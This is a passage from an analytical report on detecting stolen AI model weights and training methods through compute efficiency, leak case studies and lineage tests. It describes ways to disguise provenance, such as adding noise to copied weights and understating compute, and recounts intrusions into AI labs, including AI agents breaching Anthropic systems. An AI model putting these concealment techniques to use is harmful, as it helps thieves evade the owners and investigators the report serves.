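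The 20-fold row should be read with caution, because Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly other developers could match a capability once somebody had reached it, rather than how fast leaders' own methods improve. He thinks catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on the leading models' outputs and know that the goal is reachable. His figure is better used to estimate when a rival with 10²⁶ FLOP could match the leader's 10²⁷ model. At 20-fold a year, that would take about nine months with no growth in the rival's chips. In that time, the leader's methods would have improved about 2.3-fold at the threefold rate, so the leader could match its own old model with 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival would therefore have an A of about 4 without having stolen anything.

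This may overstate catch-up. Scher's compute figures mostly leave out post-training, and he scored reasoning models at their highest effort, when they use a lot of inference compute. A critic commenting under his post argued that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. But the critic, taking Scher's data at face value, still made a forecast that implied a 13-fold reduction in a year, and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

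### Estimating apparent efficiency from scores

The equation used by Ho and colleagues also gives a way to estimate A. If the leader's newest model has score S₁ and compute F₁, and the rival's has S₂ and F₂, then

A = (F₁ ÷ F₂) × e^((S₂ − S₁)/k)

Suppose a rival used a tenth of the leader's compute and scored 0.3 lower. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gain about 0.55 a year, so the rival would be about six and a half months behind. With the average k of 0.168, its A is 1.7, which would rule out a lab that had only the leader's methods. But k was 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which give an A of 2.2 and 0.8 respectively. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. The same scores can therefore put a lab on either side of the limit, depending on k.

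If the two models score the same, A is the ratio of their compute, whatever the value of k. Uncertainty about k therefore does not affect the strongest signal, which comes from a weight thief whose model matches the victim's. But a thief that used 10²⁴ FLOP and believably claimed to have used 10²⁶ would appear to have an A of 10 instead of 1,000.

### What else can raise apparent efficiency above 1

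An A of 10 has several innocent explanations. One is that the rival has better methods than the leader. Epoch AI sees some reason to expect this of labs that are short of chips, because they have more to gain from risky ideas that save compute, and it gives two DeepSeek inventions as examples. But it doubts that such labs find new methods faster overall, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest companies can pay the best researchers. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed reasoning models and modern transformer-based language models. A single breakthrough can still be large. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models were equivalent to a tenfold saving in compute on some science and mathematics tests. If a small lab had made that discovery first, its A on those tests might have been about 10 until others caught up.

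Distillation can also raise A, because the count leaves out the teacher's compute. The evidence on how much it raises A is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, but a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems. Across a broader range of tests, Epoch AI guesses that the saving is a few-fold and probably not tenfold. The smallest students still fall far short of the teacher. On GPQA, R1 answered 72% of the questions correctly, the 32-billion-weight student 62%, and the 1.5-billion-weight student 34%. A high A on one test with an ordinary A on the rest therefore suggests distillation, or training aimed at that test, more than theft of a whole model.

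Undercounted compute has the same effect. A lab may have undeclared chips, or it may start from an open-weight model that somebody else pretrained and report only the compute it added. In the second case, the reported compute falls short just as it would if the lab had stolen the weights, even though the model's maker released them freely. Checking which model the lab started from would distinguish this case from theft, and is easy when the lab names the model.

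Lastly, A may be calculated against the wrong leader. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Measured against xAI, OpenAI had an A of about 5. Grok 4 is more likely to be the outlier than GPT-5, since Epoch AI thinks xAI's models were inefficient for their size. A test for theft should use the lab that the rival may have stolen from as the leader in the formula, while a test of whether a rival is surprisingly efficient should use whichever leading lab has the best methods.

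These effects multiply. If a lab's methods were only as good as the leader's, but it used distillation to cut its compute to a third and had three times as many chips as outsiders knew of, it would appear to have an A of 9. An A of 1,000 would be much harder to explain this way, though a careful thief would not report one.

### How long a stolen method stays valuable

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon something better replaces them and how soon other people discover them independently.

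Suppose a lab steals a secret method that halves the compute needed for training. This doubles its effective compute, which is worth about three months at fifteenfold yearly growth. The victim publishes the method six months after the theft. If the thief takes two months to get the method working and three months to train a model, it has that model for one month before honest competitors can start using the method. They also need to train a model, so the thief keeps some lead for a few more months, but its next model has no advantage over theirs.

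Publication does not bring any of these labs closer to the leader, because the leader was already using the method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. A large investor reaches a new capability first, and smaller ones follow as efficiency improves, but by then the large investor has advanced further. In the terms of the worked example, if a method doubles E for everyone, a tenfold gap in chips remains a tenfold gap in effective compute.

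Others may discover a method before anyone publishes it, especially once they know that it works. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. An academic team found it harder to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working from a high-level description, they built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. A thief with DeepMind's full method could have skipped much of that work, but would have lost the advantage when DeepMind published its own paper, on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

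The most valuable method to steal is therefore one that outsiders cannot guess from the finished model and that its owner does not plan to publish, because stealing an idea that shows in the product saves the thief less time.

### Why a steady leak looks like good research

In the example, published methods are a year old and stolen ones are current. Real thieves and real researchers fall in between. If a lab's methods are d months behind the leader's and methods improve threefold a year, then

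A = 3^(−d/12)

A lab that receives the leader's methods through an informant six months late has an A of 0.58, as does a lab whose own researchers need six months to work out what the leader did. With a three-month delay, both have an A of 0.76. Both labs train their own weights, improve with each generation, and stay a roughly constant distance behind the leader as long as the ratio of their chips to the leader's does not change.

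Measurement can't separate them either. Between published methods and perfect theft, A ranges only from 0.33 to 1, a factor of three, and even a "confident" estimate of one model's training compute in Epoch AI's database can be off by that much. Following a lab over several generations of models would average out some of the error in its compute estimates, but not an error in k or the bias of a benchmark that favours one lab's style of model.

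Methods can also spread legally, which makes stolen methods even harder to tell from independent work. Epoch AI lists gossip between researchers, moves between companies and reconstruction from public information as ways methods spread. A researcher who changes jobs and remembers how the old employer trained its models may raise the new employer's A as much as a stolen document would.

A leak might become detectable when it stops. If the leader shut the thief out, the thief's A would drift from near 1 towards 0.33 over the following year, and its lag would grow from about 10 months to about 15. An independent lab that had been learning from the leader's papers would show the same decline if the leader stopped publishing. Checking whether the decline followed a change in the leader's security or in what it publishes should help tell the two cases apart. A thief might also copy arbitrary details,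 such as an odd setting, along with an unpublished method. An independent lab could easily arrive at the same method, but it would be unlikely to make the same arbitrary choices. Compute figures don't reveal these choices, so an investigator would need the lab's code or documents.

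## Known cases of leaked or uncredited weights

The origin of a model's weights is known in four public cases, which can be used to check the predictions for stolen weights. In October 2022 hackers stole an image generator from the company NovelAI. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA language models on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that became known as Miqu. The fourth case was uncredited reuse, not theft. In May 2024 three developers released Llama3-V, which closely matched a Chinese model whose makers had already published its weights. It is included here because outsiders had to examine the model to work out where it came from.

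### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories, began selling AI-drawn anime pictures as well on 3 October 2022. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) describes how its owner, Anlatan, collected anime-style images and used them to further train Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights were already public. Three days after the picture service opened, hackers attacked the company's server and released the model and its training code. Anyone could then download the files and make a picture at home in a few seconds for free, while NovelAI's customers paid $10 to $25 a month.

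The people who downloaded the leaked model spent nothing on training it, and they quickly passed it on. In a takedown notice, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to remove a page that linked to the leaked files, along with 23 copies of that page. The copies had "lowvram" in their names, which suggests they were meant for people whose graphics cards had little memory. Anlatan complained that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. Removing the pages would not delete files that people had already saved.

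Hobbyists also built new models from the leaked one. One way to do this is merging, which averages the weights of two or more models with the same layout. Merging needs almost no compute and makes a model's ancestry hard to trace. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a user opened a discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*. The user wanted to avoid accidentally training on stolen weights. The model's creator replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have come in through the other models in the merge. The creator had forgotten which models those were, so could not check.

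A trace of NovelAI's weights in another developer's model would show that the model descends from the stolen file, but not that the developer stole anything or knew about the theft. A lab that starts from an open-weight model of uncertain origin could also inherit stolen weights without knowing it.

The creator replied that the merged model was "not going to improve anymore" and that remaking it would be expensive. This also fits the predicted ceiling, since merging can combine what several models have learned, but going much beyond that takes training.

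One feature of NovelAI's model shows how easily a training method can be mistaken for evidence of copied weights. Stable Diffusion uses a separate network called CLIP to turn the user's prompt into numbers, which it normally takes from CLIP's last layer. In a post about its improvements, NovelAI described testing prompts such as "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". The red of the dress tended to appear in the character's hair and eyes too, especially with the last layer, and the company trained its model on the second-to-last layer instead. NovelAI later published its oldest anime model, probably the one the hackers took, and told users to change the "CLIP skip" setting to 2 so that their software would use the same layer.

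A hobbyist's model that works best with this setting may descend from the stolen weights. Its maker may instead have read the post and trained Stable Diffusion in the same way. The hackers also released the training code, so the maker may have used stolen methods but no stolen weights. The setting alone does not show which explanation is correct.

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. Somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. Torrents let users download files from one another's computers, so Meta had no single server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks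 Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

Within days, 4chan users claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines. On 6 March The Verge asked a developer known as shawwn whether he had run the models himself or only repackaged the download, and he later published the transcript of the interview. The largest model had 65 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 65 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end data-centre chip of the time. People shared the files as LLaMA, so nobody had to investigate where they came from.

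The best cost figures come from people who had the weights lawfully. Stanford researchers, who had obtained LLaMA for academic use, released Alpaca ten days after the leak. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA, which has 7 billion weights, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They reported that this took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

Meta had reported using about 82,000 hours on the same type of chip to pretrain that model. The figure is consistent with the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. For 7 billion weights and a trillion tokens, that comes to 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which an A100 would deliver in 82,000 hours at about 45% of its peak speed.

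Alpaca's own training took 24 chip-hours, about 1/3,400 of what Meta's pretraining used. If we take Meta as the leader and count only the compute that Stanford added, Alpaca's apparent efficiency was about 3,400, the same order of magnitude as the 1,000 in the worked example. Anyone who had downloaded the files from 4chan could have done the same training for the same money, since the weights were identical.

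Alpaca also relied on distillation. The Stanford team generated the 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for less than $500. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model won 89. The judges were members of the Stanford team and many of the tasks were everyday ones such as drafting emails, so the near-tie is weak evidence of how the models compare on harder tasks. The team warned that Alpaca often hallucinated.

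Meta's weights saved Stanford more compute than OpenAI's answers did. The 52,000 examples made from those answers come to a few million tokens, while LLaMA's pretraining text had about a trillion. A model trained on the examples alone would hardly have learned to write a sentence. Alpaca got nearly all its knowledge and fluency from Meta's weights, and it learned to follow instructions from OpenAI's answers. A lab that has only a competitor's answers needs a good pretrained model from somewhere else, and if it pretrains one itself, the compute it has used will include that training.

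### Mistral's Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named Miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. According to Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*, several posts on the model's page pointed to its prompt format, the arrangement of markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Suspicion fell on Mistral, a French AI company, and some users thought the company might have leaked the model itself, since it was known for releasing new models without any announcement, according to VentureBeat.

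Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had shared quite openly. The customer had lawful access to the weights, so the leak was a breach of trust by its employee rather than a hack.

The Decoder reported that in early tests by users, the leaked copy equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, on most measures. It sometimes beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a service, and it came second to GPT-4 on one benchmark. The tests were quick and informal, and none of the users who ran them had paid for any training.

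The copy was also quantised, meaning that each weight had been stored with fewer digits to save memory. At half a byte per weight, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes, which fits on two gaming graphics cards. Quantising usually makes a model slightly less accurate. It also makes further training awkward, because training adjusts weights by amounts too small to show up in the shortened numbers. Converting the file back to longer numbers makes training possible again but does not restore the lost digits. A thief who wants to build on a stolen model would therefore prefer the original file, though the smaller one may be better for just running it.

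Mensch said that pretraining had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. Miqu was therefore already four months old when it leaked. The people who downloaded it started with a four-month lag behind Mistral, and the lag grew over time.

Mensch explained that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, to have something to offer its first customers quickly. A test that compared Miqu's weights with those of known models might therefore have found a relationship with Llama 2 and pointed to Meta, rather than Mistral, as the victim. To identify Mistral, an investigator would need a feature that Mistral had added to Llama 2. The prompt format was one such clue, although any developer can copy a format. Mensch also said the leaked copy was watermarked but did not explain how the watermark worked, so it is unclear whether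 it helped Mistral find the employee who leaked it. If each customer's copy had a different mark, Mistral could have traced the file to the customer that leaked it.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

Llama3-V was a model that could answer questions about images. Its developers, Mustafa Aljadery and two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, announced it on 29 May 2024. According to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*, they claimed that it could be trained for under $500 and performed comparably to GPT-4V, Gemini Ultra and Claude 3, which were then among the strongest models.

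An outsider who knew only the compute and the scores would have had little reason to doubt that the developers had themselves taught the model to handle images. Its name showed that it was built on Llama 3, which Meta had released openly, and adding this ability to an existing language model can be cheap. At $2 an hour for a chip, $500 buys 250 chip-hours, about ten times what Alpaca's training took.

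In a Hugging Face discussion thread, the user pzc163 accused Llama3-V's developers of copying a MiniCPM model by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The two models had the same structure and configuration, and their code appeared to differ only in formatting and variable names. They also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, including special tokens that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. A Llama3-V developer replied that the tokenizer came from an earlier MiniCPM model, but pzc163 showed that the earlier file was different. The developers then deleted pzc163's question from their project page.

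Copied code doesn't prove copied weights, because a developer can train a new model with somebody else's code. The MiniCPM team therefore examined the weights that Llama3-V's developers had published, and found that they ran correctly in MiniCPM's own software once the parameters were renamed. This showed that the two models' layouts matched exactly, but the layout of a new model trained with the same code would match too.

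The stronger evidence was that Llama3-V could read characters written on bamboo slips during China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). The MiniCPM team had trained its own model to do this but had not announced the feature. The team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and had not released the images. When it tested several models built on Llama 3 on 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave the same reading for 87% of them, while no other pair of models agreed on any.

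They also failed on the same images. Llama3-V misread 236 and MiniCPM 194, and 182 of these were the same images. If the errors had been unrelated, about 46 would have coincided:

1,000 × 0.236 × 0.194 ≈ 46

Some images are hard to read, so two unrelated models would share more than 46 errors, but probably not 182. The two models agreed on about 870 images and were both right on 752, so they gave the same wrong reading on about 118 of the 182.

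One weakness of the test is that the other models could not read the script, so their lack of agreement can't be used to estimate how often two models that had learned it separately would agree. But Llama3-V's developers would have needed the unreleased images to learn it separately, and it is hard to see how they could have got them. The team found the same pattern in a second unannounced feature, which let the model operate websites. Llama3-V made the same errors as the team's model in a format that the team had only recently invented for its own use.

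Another GitHub user, yangzhizheng1, suggested that Llama3-V was MiniCPM with noise added, meaning small random changes to the weights. The team followed that user's instructions to make a noisy copy of its own model, and the copy scored almost the same as Llama3-V on the bamboo slips. Added noise would explain why the two models agreed on 87% of the images rather than all of them, and why Llama3-V made somewhat more errors. The team raised this possibility only as a question. If it is right, the noise would have defeated a check for identical files while preserving the model's characteristic behavior.

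Garg and Sharma apologised on 3 June, five days after the launch, and said that the model had been taken down. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reported their concession that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that they also admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. TechNode (2024) reported that Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, had condemned the plagiarism.

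The developers' admission covered only the architecture. The evidence that they copied the weights comes from tests by the MiniCPM team, which had an interest in the outcome. However, the team re-uploaded the withdrawn model so that others could repeat the tests, and nobody has offered a better explanation than copying for the bamboo slip results. MiniCPM's weights were free to download, so the developers' offence was presenting the work as their own.

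### Reports about frontier models

All four models were well below the best of their time or were already free to download. The question is harder for a closed frontier model, and headlines about theft can mislead. A March 2026 entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), combined two events. Its summary is machine-written, and the OECD does not present it as its own view. In the first event, Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of mass accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models, which is distillation. In the second, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. Neither event exposed Claude's weights, because the accusation concerns the model's outputs and the published code was for the software around the model.

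A month later, Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its announcement on 7 April and still had access. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because of its skill at hacking. Gizmodo described how the group got in. Its members belonged to a Discord chat that uses bots to search GitHub for signs of unreleased models. They combined information from a data breach at the AI training company Mercor with the access of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's online location. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought such a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access.

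The group used Mythos without permission, but by these accounts it did not have the weights. The model ran on someone else's chips, and Anthropic could end the access by closing the route. Such users need no compute of their own for training or inference, so while they have access they look even more efficient than someone who stole the weights. To keep any of the capability after losing access, they would have to distil Mythos into their own model.

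These incidents do not establish whether anyone has stolen a frontier lab's weights. A lab may not notice that its weights were copied, or may choose not to announce it, so a lack of news reports is weak evidence that no theft has happened.

### From public leaks to a secret theft

The known cases are a biased sample, because they became public through the recipients' own actions. People publicly posted NovelAI's model, LLaMA and Miqu. Alpaca's makers named the model they had built on. Only the Llama3-V developers tried to hide their source. They renamed variables but left MiniCPM's special tokens in the tokenizer, and they published their weights, which let the MiniCPM team run the test that exposed them. Huawei, by contrast, rejected a claim that its Pangu model was derived from another company's weights, leaving outsiders to argue over the statistics.

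If a state kept a stolen model on its own servers, investigators could not inspect its prompt format or test it on bamboo slips. Outsiders exposed Llama3-V within a week, but that is no evidence of how long such a theft would stay secret.

LLaMA and Miqu spread in days partly because a single chip or a pair of gaming cards could run them, so their speed of uptake is not a direct guide to how fast a stolen frontier model would be put to use. Running one copy of a frontier model of several terabytes takes dozens of data-centre chips and engineers who can split it across them, which a government or a large company has but a forum user does not.

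None of the recipients had much compute of their own, so these cases cannot show how far a well-equipped lab could improve stolen weights with further training. In the closest example, which was legal, Mistral used a large cluster to retrain a strong set of weights from Meta, and the resulting model beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. An outsider who did not know about Llama 2 would have thought that a young company had reached that result with far less compute than its rivals.

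## Known cases of stolen methods

The leaks of weights became known because somebody published a model. Thieves have no reason to publish a stolen method, so the cases below came to light in other ways. For example, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television, and Korean investigators found photographs of a chip recipe on a server they were searching for another case. In the AI cases, no thief is known to have trained a model with the stolen methods. The chip case did end in a product, so it is the best available test of the prediction that someone who steals methods still needs equipment, money and time.

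### OpenAI's messages and code

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI said the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, its internal messaging service. No rival is publicly known to have received the details.

Anyone who did receive the stolen methods would still have needed a training run about as expensive as OpenAI's. It would also be hard to show that a later model had benefited from the hack, because second-hand reports about GPT-4's training circulated outside the company.

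That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after the hack. In it he warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, but the memo is not evidence that China had done so.

Reuters also spoke to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. OpenAI responded that its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted repositories, and that the main one contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. One of the five agreed that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

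These accounts are anonymous and partly describe the past. They show that theft would have been easy, not that it happened. But the risk depends heavily on how many people can read a document. If each reader had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of passing it to a rival (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is 0.2% a year with 20 readers and 18% with 2,000.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's main repository through employees' ChatGPT accounts. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) says that this took less than 72 hours and less than $3,000 of AI use, and that OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. The researchers reported their findings, so this was a test of OpenAI's security rather than a theft.

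### Anthropic's Slack

Three months later another security start-up, Cathedral, did much the same to Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached Slack messages, meeting transcripts and salary data. According to Reuters, employees discussed sensitive details of models in some of the Slack channels the agents reached.

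Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. Anthropic also said it had cut off access the same day and had no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security. Infobae points out that Cathedral, which sells cyber security to the US government, gains from an alarming report, and that Anthropic has an obvious interest in a reassuring one. Alex Stamos, a security executive at the AI company Cognition who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found something big.

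Nobody has reported that a rival obtained Anthropic's methods this way. Still, in all three intrusions the outsiders reached messages or code, while the companies said their weights were untouched. That fits the expectation that methods are easier to steal than weights, because researchers have to discuss methods to work together.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They were more about the hardware and software used to train models than about how to train any particular model.

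A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, when he copied the files, that China's government would benefit, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

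It is less clear what Ding did with the files. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. In one document, the company described Google's platform of ten thousand chips and wrote "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This shows his intent, but no computing platform or model that Zhisuan built from the files is publicly known, so there is no efficiency to measure.

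If Zhisuan had succeeded, outsiders could easily have mistaken faster chips for better training methods. A lab that used stolen software to raise its chips from 30% of their peak speed, the share Epoch AI assumed for ImageGPT, to 45% would get 50% more FLOP from them. Its training methods would be no better, but outsiders who still assumed 30% would overestimate its training efficiency by 50%.

The gain would also depend on the hardware, because software written for Google's own chips would need reworking to run on Nvidia's or Huawei's.

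### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Alfozan was not authorized to attend meetings in the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and technical progress.

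Prosecutors say Alfozan used AI chatbots to help him build the device, asking about speech-triggered recording, Wi-Fi and an encrypted memory card (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). According to a court filing described by Reuters, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer denies any foreign plot. Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations or trying to, and has not been convicted.

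OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover what he might have learned from the recordings. Two hours of talk at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or about 100 kilobytes of text. This is ten times Dean's estimate of the size of the most useful methods a lab produces in a month, although most of what executives say in a meeting is not a method and they are more likely to discuss which research directions look promising.

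### Samsung's memory-chip recipe

Samsung's dispute with the Chinese company CXMT concerns DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In 2016, the year CXMT was founded, Samsung was the only company mass-producing 10-nanometre-class DRAM, a label for chips with features between 10 and 19 nanometres wide. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won ($1.2 billion) over five years to develop the technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Are Samsung, CXMT headed for an international legal showdown over chip secrets?*

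The stolen method was a process recipe, which lists the steps for making a chip in order, with the equipment and settings for each. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* says a Samsung engineer named Park allegedly copied it by hand onto 12 pages in September 2016 and took them to CXMT. Park is still at large. The newspaper's earlier article named a different former employee, Jeon, as the person who copied it.

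Jeon managed CXMT's equipment purchases. He denied the charges at his first trial, confessed on appeal, and in October 2026 had his sentence cut from seven years to five. Kim, another former Samsung employee, headed CXMT's first development team and was sentenced to six years and four months.

Jeon's testimony is a rare account of a company's progress before and after it got a stolen method. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT*, he said that CXMT's first recipe was far from complete. After Park arrived, the 615-step recipe came together quickly, and the order of the steps barely changed afterwards. In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to equipment, which Jeon said no company would do unless it was certain the recipe would work.

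Jeon had a reason to be helpful, because the court counted his testimony in a related case in his favour. But investigators also found photographs of Samsung's recipe on a server, in a file titled "reference photos".

Other defendants say they did not know of any stolen recipe and that former Samsung engineers had worked out the process from their combined experience. 진 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea, in *'삼성 D램 기술 CXMT 유출 혐의' 2명, 징역 10년·7년 구형*, that one engineer's lawyer said at the closing hearing that no email, message or USB record linked his client to the files. Another defendant's lawyer said his client had drawn diagrams for only the first 309 steps and that nobody had tested them in production. Six people stood trial together, and the court is due to give its verdict on them in February 2027.

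CXMT began mass-producing 10-nanometre-class DRAM in 2023, seven years after Park allegedly copied the recipe. This fits the prediction that stolen methods save research but not production. The theft could replace much of Samsung's 1.6 trillion won of development work, but CXMT still had to order equipment for almost the same sum in 2018. Korea JoongAng Daily describes that order as all the equipment for the planned output, while 진 defines the Korean industry's term for such an order as the minimum needed for trial production. If 진's definition is right, the full factory cost more.

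CXMT also had to hire people who could make the recipe work. It offered former Samsung engineers at least twice their previous pay after tax, and guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won ($2.2 million). Jacobs reports in *Ten former Samsung employees charged over DRAM technology leak to China* that CXMT started making HBM2, a type of stacked memory used with AI chips, in 2024. That was about two years earlier than outsiders had expected, but HBM2 was still several generations behind the best memory.

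However, seven years is a poor guide to the delay in AI, because chip factories take years to build and tune, while a lab that already has enough AI chips can use a stolen training method in its next run, which may last perhaps three months. Seven years may also overstate how long the recipe took to help CXMT, because the company was already making less advanced DRAM before 2023 and may have used the recipe for that too.

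### Methods that leave with staff

Park needed a notebook because nobody can memorise some 600 steps with their settings. Colleagues photographed the notes, and the photographs led to prosecutions. After the first arrest, Park reportedly complained that he had told his colleagues not to take photographs. When an AI researcher carries a method to a new employer from memory, investigators have no file to match against the victim's, and the researcher may not think of the method as a secret.

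Changing jobs is also legal. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still protects specific confidential information, but people can use their general skills and experience wherever they work.

A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had co-written the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, so they knew how to train a large language model without stealing anything. An outsider comparing Anthropic's first models with its compute would have seen a new company with methods close to the leader's, just as if it had stolen them.

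Even in court, it can be hard to tell whether engineers used their own experience or stolen methods. Samsung's display subsidiary accused the Chinese screen maker BOE of hiring its employees to get manufacturing secrets. In a preliminary ruling in July 2025, the US International Trade Commission found that BOE had misappropriated trade secrets, but the two companies settled that November. In the CXMT case, the defendants argued that they had acted lawfully by pooling their memories. Such a dispute is easier to settle when the method is a long recipe, because independent engineers would be unlikely to make hundreds of the same choices in the same order. A one-sentence training trick involves too few choices for that comparison.

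The known cases are probably the clumsier thefts. Victims also have little reason to publicise a theft. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, for example, did not become public until the following year.

### What the cases reveal about compute

Unlike compute figures, a court record can show when a theft happened and what the thief took. An investigator could then check whether a rival's apparent efficiency rose soon after the theft. This check isn't possible in the AI cases, because nobody has identified a lab that received the methods and then trained a model with them. DeepSeek, for example, is not known to have received anything from these thefts. Even with a known recipient, the rise might be no larger than the error in the estimates of its compute.

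Which figure would change also depends on what was stolen. The GPT-4 details might have raised apparent efficiency by making each FLOP of training more productive. Ding's files would mainly have helped a lab get more FLOP from each chip. News of which research directions look promising would have let a lab use less compute on experiments and more on its final run. An investigator who looked only at apparent efficiency could miss the last two gains.

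Prosecutors in the CXMT case did cite the company's output as evidence, saying that its production in 2023 was "difficult to explain" without Samsung's process. People now argue similarly that a Chinese model is too good for its developer's chips. But investigators had found the photographs in 2022, before that production began, so they did not discover the theft from the output.

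## Experiments that test where a model's weights came from

Compute figures can only suggest that a lab copied another company's weights. Investigators with access to the suspect model can use a lineage test to check more directly whether it descends from the other company's model. Some lineage tests require the weights, while others only require querying the model. A model is a descendant if someone made it from another model's weights, for example by training them further or quantising them. A distilled student is not a descendant because it has its own weights.

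### Comparing two sets of weights

Comparing two files number by number fails as soon as further training changes the weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, devised a test that tolerates such changes. It relies on the way language models are built. A model consists of dozens of blocks. Each block receives a list of d numbers that represents a token, works out a correction, and adds the correction to the list. Part of the correction comes from two tables of weights. The first table, W_in, spreads the d numbers over a longer list, and the second, W_out, brings them back to d. The test has five steps:

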